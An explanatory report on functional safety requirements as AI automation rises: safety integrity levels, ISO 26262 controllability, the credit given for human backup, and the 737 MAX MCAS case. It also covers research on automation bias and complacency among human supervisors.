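# Functional safety requirements by level of AI autonomy, and the hazards of human-AI interaction

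## What do functional safety and levels of automation mean?

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly when something goes wrong. For example, a sensor and a valve that cut off the gas when a burner flame goes out provide functional safety. A thick wall around the boiler also protects people, but passively. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, excludes walls, dikes and safety margins from the term. The field's main standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. The current edition dates from 2010. Many of the standards for process plants, cars, railways and machinery build on IEC 61508.

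A level of automation describes how far a system acts without human supervision and control. It matters for functional safety when an AI system takes over a person's work, because that person was often also the one who noticed trouble and stopped the machine.

### From hazard to safe state

A metal press can illustrate the terms, whose definitions come from IEC 61508. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in functional safety, repeats these definitions. The Bureau of Indian Standards published that report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

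The press, with its frame, motor and ram, is the equipment under control. The controller that runs the ram is the separate control system. The closing ram is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. If the ram comes down while a hand is beneath it, that is a hazardous event, and the risk combines the probability of the injury with its severity. A safety function brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, for one specific hazardous event. The press's safety function detects the hand and stops the ram before it reaches the hand, and the safe state is a stationary ram. A press that could also throw metal fragments would need another safety function for that event.

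Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, illustrate safety functions with two kinds of stop: an emergency stop, which a person triggers by pressing a button, and a protective stop, which a sensor triggers. Both bring a press's ram to rest, but the emergency stop works only if someone is there, sees the danger and reacts in time. Stopping is a simple safe state for a press. An aircraft in flight has no safe state that simple, and a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard.

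Halting the ram is also only the second-best protection. The IEC 61508 series recognises an order of priority for reducing risk, which TR 5469 sets out in three steps. Designers first try to make the equipment inherently safe, for instance by narrowing the opening until no hand fits through it. They then reduce the remaining risk with guards and protective devices, such as a cage or a light curtain (a row of light beams that stops the press when something interrupts one). Last, they provide information for users, such as labels and manuals. A narrow opening protects a tired operator as well as an alert one, which a warning label cannot do. Functional safety belongs to the second step, and TR 5469 deals with AI only in that step.

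It is less settled where a human supervisor belongs in this order. An instruction to watch the machine and step in, with nothing more, counts as information for users, the weakest kind of measure. Yet the IEC definition of functional safety ends with the words "other risk reduction measures", and TR 5469 takes them to include non-technical functions. Lundteigen finds the definition too vague to apply and substitutes her own, which covers only active systems with electrical, electronic or programmable technology. Under her definition, procedures for responding to alarms belong to what she calls organisational safety. People contribute to safety under both definitions, which differ on whether that contribution counts as functional safety.

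### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for how reliably a safety function must work, with SIL 4 the strictest. Cars have related grades, ASIL A to D. A SIL applies to a single function, such as stopping a press's ram, and never to the whole press. Engineers determine the SIL by comparing the risk without protection to the risk they will accept. The function must provide whatever risk reduction other measures don't.

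Some functions, such as a trip that shuts down a chemical reactor at high pressure, act less than once a year on average. For these "low-demand" functions, the standard uses the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function fails when it has to act. Intertek (2026), a testing company, notes that such a function may sit idle for years before it is needed. For functions that act more often or continuously, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour.

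| Level | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Worst case in the band | Dangerous failures per hour (high or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 failure in 10 demands | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The probability converts directly into risk reduction. Lundteigen takes a function with a PFD of 0.005, which lies in the SIL 2 band, and a dangerous situation that arises once a year:

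hazardous events per year = demands per year × PFD = 1 × 0.005

That is one hazardous event every 200 years instead of one every year. The risk reduction factor is the reciprocal of the PFD, in this case 200.

The press belongs in the hourly column because an operator who feeds it by hand can break the light beam hundreds of times in a shift. A curtain that failed once in a hundred demands would miss several stops before the shift ended. The upper limit for SIL 3, 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, equals one failure in about 1,100 years of continuous operation. SIL 4 is even harder to achieve, and Lundteigen reports that some industries exclude it as unrealistic. Many railway signalling functions are nevertheless rated SIL 4 because few other measures could help reduce the risk.

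A higher SIL requires more rigorous development and more reliable hardware, often with a spare channel so that the function still works if one channel has a fault. In the tables that Lundteigen adapts from the standard, computer-aided checking for error-prone programming constructs has no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2 but is highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4. Mathematical specification methods have no recommendation at SIL 1 but are among the recommended options from SIL 2 upwards. The assessor must also be more independent of the designer at higher levels. Under Part 1 of IEC 61508, an independent person can assess the design of a SIL 1 function, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation.

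### Random and systematic failure

The probabilities in the table cover only some of the ways a safety function can fail. Random hardware failures come from wear or chance, such as when a relay contact sticks or a light source burns out. Nobody can predict which part will fail next, but the failure rate across many parts is steady enough to use in calculations. A second channel helps because two independent parts seldom fail together.

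A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a mistake in the specification, the program or the maintenance procedure. Suppose a designer places the light curtain so close to the ram that the press cannot stop in time. Every press built from that drawing has the fault, and only a change to the design removes it, because a second curtain in the same position would also trigger too late.

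Safety engineers met a version of this problem in the 1980s, when programmable controllers began to replace relays. According to Lundteigen, sceptics objected that software was hard to verify, that its faults could stay hidden until an unusual condition triggered them, and that a careless update could introduce new ones. IEC 61508 grew out of the effort to answer these objections. It addresses them largely by controlling how software is developed. Engineers write down what the software must do, then check each stage of the work against those requirements.

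Machine learning weakens that answer at its first step, because a learned model's behaviour comes more from data than from a written specification. Imagine a press that replaces the light curtain with a camera and a neural network trained on pictures of hands. The network learns what counts as a hand from those pictures, and no document lists everything that does. If the pictures include almost no dark gloves, the network may repeatedly miss a gloved hand, although no component has broken. The failure is still systematic, because it has a definite cause and every copy has the same weakness, but reviewers have lost their usual means of finding it beforehand. TR 5469 adds that the parameters of such networks are often too complex for people to understand and verify, and that a model that keeps learning in service moves away from the behaviour its makers tested.

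A second network helps only if it differs from the first. Egawa and Mariani list ways to make it differ, including using a different team, training data, labelling rules and sensors. Lundteigen concludes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI at all. TR 5469 states more mildly that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

### Levels of automation

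Part of the difficulty is that people hand over tasks without specifying every decision. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of driving from York to London. A person told to make that drive works out the details along the way, and a machine that takes over has to make those decisions too. Scales of automation describe how much of a task the machine has taken over.

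TR 5469 reproduces a general scale of automation from ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology. At the lowest level, no automation, the operator fully controls the system. At the next, assistance, the system helps the operator. In partial automation, some sub-functions run by themselves while an external agent, typically a person, keeps control of the system. In conditional automation, the system sustains a specific task and the external agent stands ready to take over. In high automation, the system performs parts of its mission without outside intervention, and in full automation it performs the whole mission. The highest level is autonomy, in which the system can change its own goals or its operating domain without external intervention, control or oversight.

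That last step is demanding, and people commonly call systems autonomous without requiring it. McDermid and colleagues define an autonomous system as one that can operate independently of human control, and give London's Docklands Light Railway as an example. Its trains cannot set themselves new goals, so on the ISO/IEC scale they reach full automation at most. "Autonomous" can therefore describe quite different machines in different documents.

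Several industries have their own automation scales, including the AI levels of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The best known is the road vehicle scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021). Its six levels depend on who performs the driving task and who serves as the fallback when the automated feature cannot continue.

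| SAE level | Who drives while the feature is on | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 No driving automation | The driver | The driver |
| 1 Driver assistance | The system steers or controls speed; the driver does the rest | The driver |
| 2 Partial driving automation | The system steers and controls speed; the driver watches the road | The driver |
| 3 Conditional driving automation | The system, under limited conditions | A user who stays ready to take over |
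| 4 High driving automation | The system, under limited conditions | The system |
| 5 Full driving automation | The system, wherever a human driver could manage | The system |

The limited conditions are the feature's operational design domain, which Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes as when and where a feature is designed to function. The person's job changes most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver has to monitor the surroundings and be ready to take control with or without warning, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. At Level 3, the system performs the entire driving task, and the driver becomes what Simmons & Simmons' *Level of Driving Automation* calls a "fallback-ready user".

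The system's design determines these roles, regardless of what people do in practice. In SAE International's example, a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. The level depends on which feature is in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at different levels during a single trip.

A single automation level for a whole task doesn't show which parts the machine performs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. A car's collision warning system gathers and analyses information automatically but leaves the decision and the braking to the driver. J3016 assigns it no level because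 a warning does not drive the car. In the four-stage model, the system is highly automated in the first two stages and not automated in the last two. This distinction is useful for safety analysis because a false warning does harm only through the driver's reaction, whereas false braking does harm directly.

McDermid and colleagues use a similar cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and analyse its two halves separately. They look for errors in the system's picture of the world during sensing and understanding, then for decisions that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect.

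### Why neither scale implies the other

A SIL rises with the harm a failed safety function would let through and how often it would do so, whereas a level of automation describes whether the person or the system acts. Automatic emergency braking acts without the driver, and a fault in it can kill, but SAE International excludes it from its scale because it intervenes only for a moment. A washing machine completes its whole programme without intervention, which amounts to full automation on the ISO/IEC scale. Lundteigen names its hazardous event as the door opening while the machine runs, with results from a wet floor to crushed fingers. How reliable the door lock must be depends on how severe the harm could be and how often someone pulls at the door, not on how much the machine does unattended.

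The level of automation affects the calculation when the analysis counted on a person to reduce risk. If a plant relied on an operator to spot a fault and press the stop button, and a new controller replaces that operator, another measure must make up the lost risk reduction.

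## How does the required safety integrity change when no person is the backup?

When a person can step in after a failure, safety analysts make an allowance called the credit for human response. In the automotive standard ISO 26262, this credit is a class based on how easily people can avoid harm, while analysts at chemical plants and refineries express it as a number.

### Controllability in road vehicles

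ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Engineers list hazardous events, each a malfunction in a particular driving situation, and rate each event on three scales. Severity ranges from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction could hurt someone, with E4 meaning more than 10% of operating time. Controllability (C0 to C3) describes how likely the driver or others involved are to avoid the harm.

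An annex to ISO 26262 ties each controllability class to the share of drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm: at least 99% at C1, at least 90% at C2, and fewer than 90% at C3. The maximum share who can't is therefore ten times as high at C2 (10%) as at C1 (1%). Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* notes that this leaves much room for judgement, because the annex doesn't specify which drivers make up the 90% or how often "usually" is.

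The three ratings together determine the ASIL. A rating of QM (quality management) means that ordinary quality controls are enough. The table below shows the standard's ratings for an event that can kill (S3).

| Controllability | Exposure E1 | Exposure E2 | Exposure E3 | Exposure E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| C3 | A | B | C | D |

The table is equivalent to adding the severity, exposure and controllability class numbers. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that the highest total, 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, gives ASIL D. A total of 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A deadly failure in a common situation therefore rises from ASIL B to ASIL D when controllability goes from C1 to C3, even though the crash itself is the same.

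*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to a system that steers a car to keep it in its lane. In one event from the full analysis by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, the car is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway when the system steers too little, and the car leaves the road and hits a rigid obstacle. The analysts rated severity S3, exposure E4 and, for a driver who is not paying attention, controllability C3, which together give ASIL D.

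With an attentive driver, the same hazard received only ASIL B. NHTSA considered 48 driving situations and kept the worst rating for each hazard, so no situation can have been rated above B. Severity and exposure stay at S3 and E4, because a driver's attention changes neither the obstacle nor the time spent on such roads. With those values, a rating no higher than B means the analysts judged the event C1 or better. According to the annex, this means at least 99% of attentive drivers would usually avoid the crash.

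| Lane-centring hazard | Level 1 | Level 2, driver attentive | Level 2, driver inattentive | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers too little and leaves the lane | B | B | D | D |
| Steers too much and leaves the lane | D | D | D | D |
| Switches off without warning | B | B | D | D |

Within Level 2, two of these hazards are rated B if the system is designed to keep the driver engaged, and D if its design doesn't ensure this. Brewer and colleagues treat inattention as foreseeable misuse and suggest presuming that the driver is disengaged unless a reliable mechanism verifies otherwise. They add that this mechanism would need its own functional safety assessment. A camera that watches the driver's eyes would then be a safety component, because the B rating holds only while the camera works.

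The required integrity in the middle row doesn't change. The analysts assumed no limit on how hard the system could turn the wheel, and a violent swerve leaves even an alert driver little time, so they gave no credit for human supervision against that failure. A designer could reduce the risk by limiting the steering force so that the driver can overpower it, although NHTSA notes that such a limit may restrict the curves the system can handle.

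For Levels 4 and 5, Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance on controllability in ISO 26262. They chose C3 as the cautious option because some of these vehicles have no steering wheel, and no rule requires another system to make up for the missing driver. C3 is also the expected rating from Level 3 upwards in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, which gives the example of an occupant who is blind or has never learned to drive.

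Some safety-related components of a driverless car can be rated below ASIL D, although Electronic Design concludes that all of them will need it. If a failure can cause only light or moderate injuries (S1), the rating cannot exceed ASIL B, even in the highest classes for controllability (C3) and exposure (E4). According to a footnote in the article, controllability also doesn't fall to zero without a driver, because the standard counts passengers and people outside the vehicle too. For example, a pedestrian may be able to step away from a slow delivery vehicle.

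*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes redefining the scale for driverless vehicles. It would replace the driver's reaction with the system's own fallback capability, and the driver's understanding of the vehicle with how well other people can predict its behaviour. Designers would then get credit for a good fallback, but they should get it only if the fallback is independent, because one that uses the camera whose failure caused the emergency may fail too. Brewer and colleagues note that ISO 26262 already accepts help from other vehicle systems, provided they are sufficiently independent.

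### Layers of protection

Process plants calculate the credit directly, using layers of protection analysis. The analyst estimates how often a dangerous situation arises and divides that frequency by the risk reduction factor of each independent safeguard.

In one example, a chemical reactor's cooling fails once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The company tolerates an explosion at most once in 50,000 years, or 0.00002 times a year.

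required risk reduction = 0.1 ÷ 0.00002 = 5,000

Suppose a reactor's risk must be reduced by a factor of 5,000. When a high-temperature alarm sounds, an operator floods the reactor with cold liquid, but fails to do so one time in ten. The operator reduces the risk by a factor of 10, so an automatic trip must reduce it by a further factor of 500. The trip may then fail in at most 1 of 500 demands, a probability of 0.002, which is in the SIL 2 band. Without the operator, the trip must provide the full factor of 5,000, so its permitted failure probability drops to 0.0002, which is in the SIL 3 band.

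IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for the process industries, caps the risk reduction an analyst can claim for a safeguard in the ordinary control system at a factor of 10. The cap also covers an alarm that reaches the operator through that system. To claim more, the company has to design the alarm as a safety function under the standard. Analysts normally claim even the factor of 10 only if the operator has a distinct alarm, a written procedure, enough time to diagnose the problem and act, and a working valve. The assumption that an operator fails one time in ten is therefore a convention, and measured failure rates can differ from it considerably.

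The calculation is sensitive to that convention. If the operator fails with probability *p*, the trip must reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000 × *p*. This exceeds 1,000, the upper limit of the SIL 2 band, when the operator misses more than one alarm in five. A plant could reach this point by keeping its operator but giving that person six other units to watch.

Automation can also make dangerous situations less frequent, because an operator who no longer runs the reactor can't upset it by mistake. Suppose a better controller halves their frequency to 0.05 a year. Without the operator as backup, the trip would still have to reduce the risk by a factor of 2,500, which requires SIL 3. SIL 2 would be enough only if the frequency fell to 0.02 a year, a fifth of the original. A company that wants to remove the operator without upgrading the trip needs evidence of an improvement that large.

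### When the operator and the system fail together

Multiplying 500 by 10 is valid only if the operator's failures are independent of the trip's. One AI model might read the reactor's sensors, activate the trip and raise the alarm. If it mistakes a dangerous temperature for a normal one, it neither activates the trip nor raises the alarm. An operator who might respond to nine alarms in ten then gets no alarm and sees nothing wrong on the screen.

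Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives formulas for failures linked in this way, as part of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The formulas start with *N*, the probability that a person fails at a task considered alone, and raise it according to how strongly the task depends on an earlier one that has failed. In the reactor example, *N* is 0.1.

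| Dependence | Probability that the operator also fails | With N = 0.1 | Risk reduction the trip must supply | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.1 | 500 | SIL 2 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.145 | 725 | SIL 2 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.229 | 1,143 | SIL 3 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.55 | 2,750 | SIL 3 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 5,000 | SIL 3 |

The formula for high dependence treats half of the first failures as bringing the second one with them. In the other half, the person fails at the usual rate:

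½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55

An operator who fails 55% of the time reduces the risk by a factor of only 1.8, so the trip again needs to meet SIL 3, even with someone at the screen.

Swain and Guttmann wrote these formulas for people in nuclear plants, such as a supervisor checking valves that a colleague has just set. Applying them to a person and an AI system extends their original use, and the fractions 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 come from judgement about human work, not from data on AI. But the conclusion doesn't depend on those exact fractions. In the reactor example, the trip needs SIL 3 as soon as more than one in nine of its failures also leaves the operator unaware. A model that controls both the trip and the alarm could easily exceed that proportion.

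A separate temperature sensor wired to its own alarm would restore much of the operator's independence, unlike a second screen fed by the same model.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation relies heavily on human backup. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 report for NASA by Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, describes the current method of assurance, in which the automated function hands authority to a human, such as a pilot, to deal with safety problems. Later that year, an error in reasoning about human backup contributed to the first of two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

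The system at fault, MCAS, was conventional software without AI. It moved the aircraft's horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor activated MCAS repeatedly, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

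Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. According to a 2019 safety recommendation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the company assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, pull back on the controls and correct the trim without exceptional skill or strength. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that the company expected a response within about four seconds, although one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

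Boeing assumed the crew would respond quickly, so it classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". US certification rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic outcome, so a "catastrophic" classification would have ruled out dependence on one sensor. The design met the certification requirements, but Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in their 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that the single sensor had appeared acceptable because of incorrect assumptions about the crew's response and an incomplete review of the effects in the cockpit.

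The pilots were also less independent of the failure than Boeing assumed in its analysis. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault that caused it. In a real failure, the same false reading also triggered a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crew had to diagnose the nose-down movement amid these warnings, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight crew manual.

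Much of this would also apply to an AI system. In its analysis, Boeing assigned the pilots a task, never tested them under the conditions the fault would create, and used their expected success to justify simpler equipment. The redesign that US regulators approved in 2020 put more of the protection into the aircraft. The software now compares both sensors, and MCAS can no longer activate repeatedly in response to one event.

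### What replaces the person

One substitute for the operator is a technical supervisor, a separate device that monitors the AI system and can override it. In the reactor, this could be a temperature switch, with its own sensor, that floods the vessel regardless of the AI model's output. If the switch fails no more than one time in ten, it replaces the operator in the calculation, and the AI-based trip needs only SIL 2 again.

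A plant would usually do better to assign the strict requirement to the switch. Engineers know how to demonstrate SIL 3 for simple hardware, but even SIL 2 is difficult to demonstrate for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training data. If the switch alone supplies the factor of 5,000, engineers don't have to rely on the AI model in the safety calculation.

An automated supervisor works well when someone can specify the unsafe condition in advance, such as exceeding a temperature limit. But a driverless car has to do things that no threshold captures, such as giving way to emergency services, which McDermid and colleagues include in their outline of how such a car should stay safe. A supervisor that checks for obstacles ahead could prevent a collision and still let the car block an ambulance. A very cautious supervisor also causes problems if it keeps stopping the car in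 traffic.

Some machines also have to keep working after a fault. Brewer and colleagues distinguish fail-safe designs, which move to a safe state after a fault, from fail-operational designs, which keep performing the essential function. A fail-safe lane-centring system can use two controllers. If they disagree, the system shuts down, because comparing them doesn't show which one is wrong. With three controllers, the two that agree can outvote the third and keep steering. The system is then fail-safe, because only two working controllers remain.

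Fail-operational steering needs duplication in the sensors, the power supply and the parts that turn the wheels, because even three controllers achieve little if they all depend on one steering motor. Brewer and colleagues give the example of electric power steering. After a motor fault, switching off the assistance is safe with an attentive driver, who can still turn the wheel by hand. With nobody ready to steer, switching it off leaves the car uncontrolled unless another system takes over. Braking the left and right wheels by different amounts can serve as a backup, since it turns the car.

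*An Overview of ISO 26262 Road Vehicle Functional Safety (Part 2)* (Lindland, 2023) describes a common way to meet ASIL D at Levels 3 to 5. Designers build two independent paths from the sensors to the steering and brakes, and develop each path largely to ASIL B. If one path fails, the other brings the vehicle to a stop off the road, because a single path no longer meets ASIL D. Lindland also describes adding a third path of ordinary automotive quality for emergency stops, which could allow the car to finish its journey. The two ASIL B paths together meet ASIL D only if they share no common cause of failure, the same condition that applied to the operator and the trip.

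The lower rating during the stop is justified partly because the stop is short. Suppose the remaining path fails once in a million hours. The chance that it fails during a two-minute stop is about 1 in 30 million. If the car instead drove on for five hours, the chance would be 150 times greater.

An early US study of automated highways by Raytheon found that reliability requirements rose considerably with each step in automation, and that the redundancy and diagnostics needed to meet them would make the vehicle highly complex.

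A human backup can also end the operation sensibly. SAE J3016 uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that a user or an automated system brings the vehicle to when the trip cannot or should not continue. The word "minimal" was chosen because the best available stop may still carry considerable risk.

The safe response to a fault depends on whether a person is ready to take over. In the analysis by Brewer and colleagues, lane centring can disengage at once if the driver is attentive. At Level 3, or at Level 2 with an inattentive driver, the system must first warn the person and keep steering for a set period. The length of that period matters because takeover times vary widely. If nobody can take over, the car slows and steers to the side of the road. If all redundant elements have failed, it stops in its lane and switches on its hazard lights. Brewer and colleagues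 acknowledge that stopping in the lane may be considered unsafe in other circumstances, but they accept it as preferable to driving at full speed with failed steering.

An "off" switch can't replace a person in every machine. A chemical reactor can keep producing heat after its feed stops, so cutting the power to its cooling pumps may cause the explosion that the shutdown was meant to prevent. A person in charge would assess the situation and choose between stopping, slowing down and continuing to a better place. Without that person, the designers have to make the choice in advance for every situation they can foresee, and the function that carries it out needs its own integrity level.

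The machine may also leave the conditions its designers planned for. McDermid and colleagues' safety process includes a separate phase for operation outside the intended domain, where handing control back to a person may be impracticable or unethical. They point out that even familiar faults, such as a loss of propulsion or communication, become harder to manage with no human present. A car whose engine fails on a bridge with no hard shoulder has nowhere to pull over, however reliable its steering is.

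## Why do people rely too much on automated systems?

Keeping a person in charge avoids some of these problems, but that person becomes a less dependable backup once a machine does the routine work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how this happens in process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the parts they don't know how to automate. Those parts usually include noticing when the automation fails and taking over.

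Bainbridge argued that nobody can properly supervise a control computer. The computer may process more variables than a person can, and faster, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it is also unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

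*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) introduced the field's usual terms by distinguishing use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means choosing to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting automation that would help. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without considering how well people will perform afterwards, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the technology. Parasuraman and Riley note that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. An operator who misses a fault late in a night shift spent watching a quiet screen has relied on the system too much, but whoever designed that job shares the responsibility.

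### Reduced monitoring

Complacency means checking an automated system less than the situation requires, typically because it has worked well so far. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first measurements of its effect on performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

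After about 20 minutes, the people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures. For some of them the routine was consistently poor, which suggests that consistent performance can reduce attention even when that performance is bad.

The difference disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task. They then detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. Since people could see the failures when they looked, the lapses came from how they divided their attention among tasks.

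Dividing attention in this way can be sensible from moment to moment. If a system fails once in 1,000 hours and an operator checks it every minute, only about one check in 60,000 finds a failure, while the other tasks need work now. But a safety analysis counts that one check as a safeguard, and the reactor operator with six other units to watch has good reasons to be looking elsewhere when the failure happens.

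Removing the operator's other tasks doesn't solve the problem for long either. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from 1950 to argue that when little happens, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour, which is no longer than one of the 1993 sessions. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to monitor the source instead, but asks who would notice if the alarm stopped working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they mean.

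Deliberately varying a system's reliability would be a poor remedy. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a computer that fails artificially often. In a better version of the idea, airport X-ray machines project images of fictitious weapons into real bags. This gives screeners something to find without making the machines less reliable.

### Wrong advice and missing alerts

Automation bias, which the EU's AI Act names as a risk for people who oversee AI, leads to errors of commission and omission. People make commission errors when they follow a wrong recommendation, such as when a radiologist orders a biopsy of healthy tissue that the software marked. They make omission errors when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, such as a tumour the software left unmarked.

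*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues to provide the clearest estimate of commission errors. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

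| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

More experienced radiologists made fewer errors when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced ones misjudged more than half of those cases. The table doesn't include ratings of the same images without a suggestion, so part of each drop may reflect the help that correct suggestions gave. The AI was also simulated, and a real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases might soon lose its users' trust.

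Doctors with training in AI make similar errors when a language model misleads them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in one group's advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Because the advice was wrong on only half the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

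*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their chances of a correct decision, but incorrect advice pushed their accuracy significantly below what it was without advice. According to the review, non-specialists and junior trainees are the most likely to agree with wrong outputs, and people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

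Language models might strengthen the bias because their writing is fluent and sounds confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Degree of automation and recovery from failure

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues examined whether these problems grow as machines take over more of a task. They combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more within one stage of the four-stage model or extends to a later stage. In an example from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, an alarm that identifies a critical situation has a lower degree of automation than a system that also advises on the response.

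For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Performance | All experiments with data | Experiments that moved from analysing information to choosing an action |
|---|---|---|
| While the automation worked | +0.51 | +0.68 |
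| By hand, after the automation broke down | −0.34 | −0.90 |

Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation went with better performance while the automation worked and worse performance after it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The effect was strongest in the six experiments where the machine went from only analysing information to also choosing the action. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who still choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation, so they cope better when they have to work manually. They found no middle level of automation that had the benefits without any drawbacks.

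The −0.90 figure calls for caution because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. The rankings also reflect only whether a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was, so nobody can convert a tau into an operator's failure probability.

Results from experts are less clear. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope plant simulator. With more automation, the crews had better situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening in the plant) and handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory results may not predict how people perform in them.

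Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the simulated plant failed to close, but the automation that guided crews through their procedures kept working. Working automation may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives wrong instructions. Wickens and colleagues also objected that the awareness measure recorded whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real difference, and the crews' own ratings did follow the lumberjack pattern.

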